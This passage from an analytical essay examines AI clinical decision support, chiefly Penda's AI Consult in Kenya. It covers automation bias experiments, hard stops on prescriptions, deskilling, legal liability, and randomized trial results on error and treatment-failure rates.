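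### Errors behind the green tick

Korom and colleagues compared AI Consult's final colour for each part of a visit with the judgement of physicians who reviewed the record. The figures include visits in which the tool ran without showing its colours to the clinician, so they measure the colours' accuracy, not clinicians' reactions to them.

| Part of the visit | Error rate, red | Error rate, yellow | Error rate, green |
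|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours gave some indication of whether a physician would find an error in the history, diagnosis or treatment, but not in the tests. Physicians still found a diagnostic error in one green visit in five and a treatment error in one in three.

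Some of these errors may be mistakes by the physicians who reported them. Two physicians agreed so rarely about treatment that, under the simple model used earlier, each would be right only about 74% of the time and would report an error in about 26% of sound plans. They reported errors in 33.6% of green visits and 68.1% of red visits, which would then correspond to real error rates of about 15% and nearly 90%. The model is only a rough guide, because the same calculation for diagnosis implies almost no real errors behind the green ticks, which is hard to believe. Even a 15% error rate would be too high for a clinician to treat the tick as approval.

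### When an expected warning fails to appear

Automation bias means giving a machine's output, or its silence, more weight than the evidence warrants. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both forms with 120 Australian medical students in their final two years. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every patient's medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient, and the students could look up any drug in a standard reference.

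For some patients the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For others it gave a correct alert about the unsafe drug. For the rest, it missed the unsafe drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and asked them to always check the reference.

| Alerts | Cases in which students missed the real error |
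|---|---|
| None, and students knew it | 49.1% |
| Correct | 8.3% |
| No warning about the real error, and a false alert about another drug | 77.8% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors. But when an alert failed to appear, students did much worse than when they had no system. Presumably they checked less carefully because they expected the system to do it.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to silence alone, because the false alert always appeared in the same case. A student who had just dealt with that alert might reasonably have thought that the system was working and had found the problem. The participants were students, and their prescriptions had no consequences. Experienced clinicians might rely on the alerts less, or more if they are busier.

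A system can miss some errors and still be worth having. If it warned of a share *s* of the errors, and students behaved as they did here, they would miss

8.3% × *s* + 77.8% × (1 − *s*)

of them. This is less than 49.1% whenever *s* is above about 41%. With the 80% sensitivity from the earlier example, students would miss about 22%. But nearly all the benefit would go to patients whose errors the system could detect, while the others would be worse off than with no system. Making the system more reliable wouldn't entirely solve this, because, as Lyell and colleagues note, people check highly accurate automation less.

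### What AI advice leaves out

A missed flag is an omission, and omissions seem to be a particular weakness of language models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. A 2026 update has 100 cases, each with ten variants, and specialists rated how helpful or harmful thousands of possible actions would be. Across 24 AI systems, advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test.

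An omission is harder for a clinician to notice than a bad suggestion. A doctor can question a dangerous drug in the advice, but an answer that leaves out an essential test looks as complete as one that includes it.

The 80% figure may exaggerate the problem. The automatic grader was strict and often counted a step as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some models may not have treated as part of the question. A critic might also do better or worse than these systems. Having somebody else's plan to review could make omissions easier to notice, but a sensible-looking plan may also give the critic no reason to look further.

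Every model also did worse on the variants, which changed details that made no difference to the right advice. If a critic has the same weakness, whether it raises a flag may depend partly on irrelevant details in the note.

### Warnings that nobody sees

AI Consult can also run in shadow mode, where it checks each visit and logs its flags without showing them to the clinician. Penda used this mode for the clinicians in its comparison group. Developers can use it to count the flags a threshold would produce before clinicians have to deal with them, and to compare clinicians who see the flags with those who don't.

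In three patient safety reports from the comparison group in Penda's study, red flags might have prevented the problem if the clinician had seen and followed them. One report concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, who died. The log contained several red flags that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

One defence of shadow mode is that these patients received the same care they would have had without AI Consult. The ethics committee reasoned similarly when it decided that patients didn't need to give additional consent. A comparison group also helps test whether showing the flags is useful, which nobody knew at the start. With about 19,000 visits in that group and a left-in-red rate of around 40%, the log would have contained red flags for more than 7,000 visits, so the one for chest pain stands out mainly in hindsight.

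But the comparison with a world without AI Consult is less convincing once the clinic has the warning. Penda reviewed red flags during the first month and found them generally good, which weakened the case for hiding the most serious ones. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, argue that health systems are ethically and legally obliged to identify and manage risks to patients. They recommend tracking near misses and naming the people who review the results of monitoring. They don't discuss shadow mode, but a log of serious warnings that nobody acted on is close to a list of possible near misses, and choosing not to read it seems a poor excuse for failing to manage those risks.

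A duty to act on the most urgent logged warnings seems reasonable, though acting on every warning would be unworkable and would end the comparison. Before the study starts, the clinic could list a few dangerous situations, such as low oxygen in an infant or chest pain with a fast heart rate, and send those warnings to a senior clinician at once. This would slightly reduce the difference between the two groups, but researchers could record each intervention and allow for it. Less urgent warnings could go to the staff who already call some of Penda's sicker patients the next day.

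### Making silence more informative

Designers have several ways to show that no flag has appeared.

| Display | What the clinician learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only that there is no flag | A failed check looks like a clean one |
| Green tick | The check ran | It is easy to read as approval |
| List of everything checked | What the check covered | Busy clinicians may stop reading it |
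| Notice of missing data or failed checks | Where the software could not help | Clinicians may assume that the rest is sound |
| Past error rate for unflagged visits | How often errors escape | It is the same for every patient |

A short notice of what the assistant could not assess would probably work better than a full list. The list is the most informative option, but clinicians are more likely to keep reading a short notice. For a coughing child, it might read "No breathing rate recorded, so pneumonia not assessed". In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students found many more errors when they knew they had no alerts than when a warning silently failed to appear, and the notice resembles the first condition.

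Ordinary code should produce the list or notice wherever possible. A program can verify that a breathing rate is missing or that it has compared a dose with the child's weight. A language model writing the list may include a check that the model did badly or not at all. A neutral grey mark labelled "checked" might also be less misleading than a green tick, since green usually means that it is safe to proceed.

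General reminders to stay alert are less promising. Lyell and colleagues report that training people about automation bias and prompting them to verify the output have had little success. A reminder that cites a past error rate, such as "physicians found a diagnostic error in one in five visits like this", is more specific, but clinicians would probably stop noticing it too.

Another approach is to catch more of the errors that go unflagged. A slower, more capable model than the one in AI Consult could review the unflagged visits that evening, in time for a telephone call. Wu and colleagues found that models improved more when a model from another company reviewed their advice than when they reviewed their own, probably because different models make partly different errors. The extra review would still produce false alarms, so it would need its own threshold, based on the burden of an unnecessary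 call.

Researchers could test the displays by adapting Lyell and colleagues' experiment. They would leave out the false alert, give clinicians some cases with errors that the tool is known to miss and some with no errors, and vary only the display. The best display would help clinicians find the most errors without making them spend much longer on the error-free cases.

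## How a flag can override the clinician's judgement

AI Consult doesn't block any actions, so a clinician can acknowledge a red flag and carry on, but they may still drop a good plan because of it. A flag overrides the clinician's judgement when they give up the plan for reasons other than the flag's clinical merit, and this happens gradually.

| Form of override | What it takes to keep the original plan |
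|---|---|
| Blocked order | Getting somebody else to release it, or meeting a listed exception |
| Required explanation | Typing a reason or choosing one from a list |
| Forced acknowledgement | One click |
| Record that others will see | Perhaps defending the plan later to a manager or a court |
| Habit of giving way | Nothing, except that the clinician has stopped weighing the plan |

The first of these is a hard stop, and the third is what *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* calls a soft stop.

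Software can also influence a decision before the clinician has made one. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes hospitals that responded to a state law partly by pre-filling opioid orders, typically with three, five or seven days' supply. The clinician can change the number of days, but sees no warning and may never think about what it should be.

### A trial of a nearly hard stop

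The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, pharmacists telephoned clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. Brian Strom and colleagues therefore began a randomized trial of a stronger measure at two hospitals in August 2006. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial.

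Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, most of them resident physicians. Half continued with the telephone calls. For the other half, the computer refused the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could bypass the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used that exception only seven times.

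The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block. In the control group, where the system recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not show it, the figure was 20 of 148 (13.5%). The block worked best in the first three months and became steadily less effective after that, though the groups still differed at the end.

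The researchers also checked each month for unintended effects and found four patients whose treatment had been delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive when it was appropriate. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The university's ethics board considered this serious enough to end the trial early. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. It also reports that the board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block was so sure to work that a control group would be unethical.

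The wording of the message helps explain the delays. When a clinician ordered warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic, the message said to stop the antibiotic and included no instructions for a patient who needed both. Strom estimated that about 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

The trial also counted an abandoned order as a desired response whether or not the patient needed the drug, so a harmful delay could improve the result. Nobody compared the two groups' bleeding rates, so it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended in the desired response, so the block accounted for roughly 85 more. Whether those 85 justify four delays depends on how many would otherwise have led to a serious bleed.

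Milder measures can also have unintended effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But surgical infections increased at one hospital after it introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

### When a hard stop is right

The threshold for showing a flag can be adapted to blocking an order. As before, *p* is the probability of an error and *S* is the harm that correcting it would prevent. Let *g* be the extra share of errors that get corrected if the software blocks the order instead of only warning about it, and *D* the harm of holding up a sound order. Blocking is better when

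*p* × *g* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

The Philadelphia trial suggests a *g* of about 0.44, although it compared blocking with a telephone call. At that value, if delaying a sound order does a tenth as much harm as the error would, the software should block only when the chance of an error is above 19%. If the delay does a thousandth as much harm, the threshold is about 0.2%. A hard stop therefore suits disastrous errors in cases where waiting is nearly harmless, even if most of the orders it blocks are sound.

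Methotrexate is a good example. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take low doses once a week, while some cancer patients take it daily. PSQH's *Call to Action* describes a man who received methotrexate through a mix-up with another drug, took 2.5 mg every day as the label directed, and died less than a month later. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, recommends that ordering systems default to a weekly dose and require a hard stop on any daily order to verify a suitable cancer diagnosis. ISMP first gave this advice in 2014 and repeats it in *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024). The 2026 edition still lists accidental daily doses among the errors that kill and injure patients.

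This block avoids most of the problems in Philadelphia. An hour's delay does almost no harm to a patient who takes a drug weekly. The main exception is known in advance, and the prescriber can confirm it in seconds. Delaying warfarin, however, could cause a clot, and the reasons for using both drugs were too varied to cover with a single menu option.

Blocking a plainly fatal dose passes the same test, as long as the limit accounts for the patient. Someone who has taken morphine for months may need a dose that would kill a person who had never taken it. Ordinary code should do the blocking, because it applies the limit the same way every time. GPT-4o chooses between yellow and red case by case, which is tolerable for a window the clinician can dismiss but would be a poor basis for withholding a drug.

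### Following wrong advice by choice

Clinicians can dismiss most flags with a click, so the larger danger is that they choose to follow wrong ones. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed more errors when the system gave a false alert and omitted the real one, and experienced doctors also follow bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

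Training doctors to be critical of AI may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the primary report on the trial of flawed suggestions that Bihorac describes. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For one group, the researchers deliberately put errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

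After adjustment, the group with flawed suggestions scored 14 points lower. The suggestions contained errors in only three of their six cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, assuming the other three were unaffected. Some of the gap is due to the benefit of good advice, because the comparison group had correct suggestions for every case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

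Both of these experiments presented the AI's answer as a recommendation. A critique comes after the clinician has committed to a plan, which should make a wrong critique easier to resist. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used that order. 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, then saw the answer of CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

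CORA's advice raised the doctors' accuracy overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%. The problems were concentrated in 48 decisions where the doctor started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its citations generously. But the same pattern held for good advice. Doctors who were wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 76.9% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, and 34.0% if none did. Reasons make a flag more persuasive whether or not it is right, which is a problem for any AI critic because clinicians need the reasons to check the flag. A reason from the patient's record, such as a negative stool test, is probably safer than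 a cited guideline, because clinicians can compare it with what they know about the patient.

Whether deferring to the AI does net harm depends heavily on how good its advice is. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right ones became wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports the opposite balance in pathology, where experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. The rate of right-to-wrong switches stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

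One promising remedy is to flag likely errors in the AI's advice as well as in the clinician's plan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a suggestion from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each suggestion, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the suggestions. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The warnings should also be more useful when half of the suggestions are wrong, as in this trial, than when only one in twenty is wrong.

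### Why outcomes may not expose a wrong label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians notice over time that a tool is wrong when their patients' results contradict it. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to an unproven drug and 30 as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

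The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients treated, "high" label | Patients treated, "low" label | Rated effectiveness, "high" | Rated effectiveness, "low" | Correct rating |
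|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works equally for all | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug works for nobody | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels changed both what the physicians did and what they believed afterwards. In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. They treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover. The first group had more recoveries because more of its patients had received the drug. To detect this, a physician would have had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label, but only about three patients in the first group were untreated.

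This explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, in which treatment made no difference to recovery. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people tend to credit a treatment when they give it often and patients often recover. Physicians who had used the useless drug more often also rated it more effective.

The physicians had some reason to defer to the labels, since they knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that following a protocol can be sensible in that situation, and they warn against applying the results directly to real practice. The study also had no group that saw labels from another source, so the effect may have little to do with AI in particular. The physicians' attitudes towards AI made no detectable difference.

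If a tool wrongly flags a drug and clinicians stop prescribing it, they will see few patients whose outcomes could show that the flag was wrong. A clinic would have to look for such errors deliberately, for example by following up patients whose clinicians prescribed the drug despite the flag.

### Losing skill or gaining it

Clinicians who get used to a tool might also perform worse without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived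 and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients in the two periods differed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a significant effect after adjusting for age and sex, though Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. If they inspected more quickly in the second period, the rate would have fallen without any loss of skill.

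Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI software. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
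| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting point after the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The Polish result corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.69. For the experienced Norwegians, it was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely there, though the two studies measured slightly different things. The Polish doctors also kept alternating between days with and without AI. One untested possibility is that alternating encourages people to look less carefully every day, whereas removing the software for good makes them adjust.

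In both studies, the software points things out while the doctor is still looking. A critic that responds only after the clinician has made a plan should harm skill less, because the clinician still practises the whole task. Skill may even have improved at Penda, where the share of visits with a red flag on the first check fell from 45% to 35% over the course of the study among clinicians who had AI Consult. Korom and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians learned to avoid red flags before receiving them.

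It is less clear what they learned. They may have become better clinicians who now count every coughing child's breaths, or they may have learned which phrases in a note make GPT-4o keep the tick green. Penda could find out by hiding the flags from some experienced users for a few weeks and having physicians rate those visits against the same clinicians' visits from before the tool arrived. It would have to choose the weeks at random and tell the clinicians when the flags were hidden, since they would otherwise read the missing flags as approval.

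### When "left in red" becomes a grade

The share of visits "left in red" at Penda fell from 35–40% to 20% after clinicians who had the tool received coaching and learned which tenth of their colleagues they ranked in.

There is a good case for doing this. Until then, showing clinicians the flags had barely changed this rate. Korom and colleagues also found that the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively trying to get clinicians to use it. A clinic that knows which clinicians routinely ignore warnings about missing vital signs has a duty to talk to them, and a private conversation about specific visits is a fairly gentle way to do it.

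One objection to the rate of red results is that it counts justified departures from the tool's advice as well as errors. In about a third of the visits where the treatment check ended in red, physicians found no treatment error. A clinician who correctly gives injections to patients who can't keep tablets down will get red results, and the quickest way to lower the rate is to prescribe tablets. The rate therefore puts pressure on clinicians to avoid justified departures as well as errors, especially if they see unusual patients.

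Ranking makes this worse, because somebody is always in the bottom tenth. Suppose every clinician had the same true rate of 20% and saw 200 patients in the period. Chance alone would put about a tenth of them above 23.6% and another tenth below 16.4%, so a clinician could move from one end of the ranking to the other without changing how they work.

Penda could keep most of the benefit by letting clinicians answer a red flag with a reason, such as "vomiting everything", and leaving answered flags out of the rate. Some clinicians would type anything to clear the window, so a senior clinician would need to read a sample of the answers. Coaching could then focus on serious flags where the clinician neither changed anything nor gave a reason. The ranking seems the easiest part to drop, since clinicians can learn as much from their own rate over time.

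### Who answers for a disagreement

A stored flag may also become evidence in court. If a patient comes to harm after a clinician dismissed a warning, the record will show that the software flagged the problem and the clinician went ahead, but it will rarely show the many other warnings the clinician dismissed correctly.

Mock jurors seem more likely to blame a clinician for missing a problem if an AI detected it. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it and 56% if there was no AI. When jurors were also told that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, that share was about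 49% rather than 73%. A clinic that knows how often its flags are wrong therefore has evidence that could protect its clinicians.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced doctors' risk of being held liable, but rejecting advice to give unusual care brought no similar protection. Both studies used short written scenarios, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation, so they are a rough guide to real verdicts. But a doctor who believes that jurors think this way has a reason unrelated to the patient to give in to a flag.

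Regulators mostly assume that the clinician will check the software. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption to say that it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

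A flag that cites the negative stool test fits the idea of independent review well, unlike a bare red mark. The reason a language model writes beside a colour may not be what determined the colour, but the clinician can still check whether the reason is true and whether it justifies the change.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. As Vinas and colleagues note, it calls for people to oversee AI in fields such as healthcare and to accept or reject its output. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to medical devices, because the Act treats them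 as products that already have their own EU safety law. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment.

A hospital could meet the wording of these duties with a training course and an override button. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained and were free to ignore the AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. A hospital would test oversight better by occasionally putting a few wrong flags into simulated cases and counting how many of them the clinicians reject.

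## What trials in clinics have found

Simulated cases can show how often clinicians reject a wrong flag, but not whether the tool helps patients. Researchers have tested language-model assistance with real patients in Kenya, in Nigeria and in a hospital emergency department. In Kenya and Nigeria, physicians who read the clinicians' notes saw clear improvement, but researchers found little or none when they followed up the patients or asked physicians who had examined them.

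### Penda's rollout

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits handled by 106 clinicians. They treated February as an adjustment period and took their main results from March and April.

Outside physicians rated a random sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often they found an error when the clinician had it. The error rates in the last column follow from the other figures. A tool that cuts an error rate *b* by a share *r* prevents one error in every *n* = 1/(*r* × *b*) visits, so *b* = 1/(*r* × *n*).

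| Part of the visit | Fall in errors with the tool | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error prevented | Error rate without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 | 28% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 | 35% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 | 57% |

By the raters' standard, clinicians who had AI Consult still made a treatment error in about 49% of visits. Because errors were so common to begin with, a modest relative improvement prevented many of them. In a clinic where only 5% of visits contained a treatment error, the same 13% relative fall would prevent one error in roughly 160 visits instead of one in 14.

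Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other group. A clinician without the tool may have told a patient to return if the fever lasted two more days but not typed it, and a rater reading the note could then mark the follow-up plan as missing. This matters less for prescriptions, which appear in the record either way, and the raters found fewer inappropriate drugs in the group with AI Consult.

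Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the visits. The group with the tool had 22% fewer treatment errors in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. They suggest the gap could be an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians who spend weeks writing notes that satisfy one language model may end up writing notes that another rates highly.

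In February, before Penda began coaching the clinicians who had AI Consult, the fall in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily be chance. Part of the coaching was to write notes during the visit rather than afterwards. The main result is therefore the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. The clinician's median time per visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% responded. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Similar shares of both groups made an unplanned return to Penda (6.0% and 6.2%).

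Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the group with the tool and five in the group without it. One patient died in each group, the infant with low oxygen and the young adult with chest pain, and Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. They thought the clinician might have prevented harm in half of the 12 reports by seeing and following the advice, and they found no report in which the advice caused harm. These judgements give a reason to make red flags reliably visible, but they were made in hindsight about a handful of cases, so they can't show that the tool saves lives.

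OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped analyze the results and selected the physician raters. Several of the other authors work for Penda, which built the tool. The raters did not know which group they were rating, which limits how far these interests could have affected the scores, but the obvious next step was an independently funded trial that measured a patient outcome.

### A randomized trial of the same tool

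That trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended, and enrolled patients until 16 July. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the record with AI Consult and 51 to use it without the assistant. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to help develop AI Consult, but had no part in the trial.

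The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians then independently judged each reported event.

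Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, the odds of failure were 23% lower after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

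### How adjustment can reverse a result

The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, or patients who are more likely to come back, the group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whether or not the tool works.

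The next table shows how this can happen, with invented numbers for two clinics.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The failure rate is lower with the tool in each clinic, but higher with it overall because three-quarters of the tool's patients came from the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results. Here it would give an odds ratio of about 0.75, while the raw figures give 1.41.

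Adjusting for the clinician works in a similar way. One clinical officer who sees hundreds of patients and has an unusual number of failures can shift a whole group's raw failure rate, but has less influence on the estimate from a model that allows for differences between clinicians.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so the uneven spread is only the most likely reason for it. They report that the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these 14 results are not independent, because the study's model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The adjusted figure is the better guide because it compares similar groups, but it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. For the whole population, they estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

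### Better notes and the same prescriptions

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. With the tool, the odds that a note recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Both results were clearly significant.

More specific measures of care hardly differed between the two groups. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, 76% in the group with AI Consult received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues also found no significant difference in the use of malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, or the care of malnourished children. Some of these groups of patients were small (only 59 patients received a malaria drug, for example), so the trial could have missed an improvement.

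Across all patients, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost about 4 cents. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the software. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits seen during the rollout did not recur.

The record system let clinicians copy text from AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so a physician who rated a note highly may have been rating some of GPT-4o's wording. Copying a sensible plan is worthwhile if the clinician also carries it out, but a rater can't tell from the note alone whether that happened.

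The panel also judged how clinicians responded to 1,000 red flags. It had rated about 92% of the flags safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, but it considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. If it approved of all 195 responses that followed the advice fully, it approved of only 89 of the other 805. Unrecorded reasons probably explain some of the responses it didn't consider justified, but seem unlikely to explain most of them.

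### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer failures

The two studies at Penda are consistent if most errors don't harm patients within two weeks. Raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool during the rollout, but treatment failed for 2% of the trial's patients. Even if errors caused every failure, fewer than one error in 25 would have led to one.

The toddler with diarrhoea, for example, would very probably have recovered on rehydration solution and zinc, with or without metronidazole. Removing the drug spared the child possible side effects and slightly reduced the pressure on bacteria to become resistant. Neither benefit would normally appear in a count of treatment failures.

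If treatment errors caused all failures, and AI Consult removed harmful and harmless errors equally often, a 13% fall in errors would reduce failures by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting the smaller fall by the same statistical standards would take nearly 70,000 patients in each group, and they had about 4,700. Their adjusted estimate is consistent with a 13% fall in failures, and also with no fall.

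The tool might do better than this if its red flags pick out the dangerous errors. But several features of the trial would have made any benefit harder to see:

- Patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral could not take part, though they may have the most to gain from a warning.
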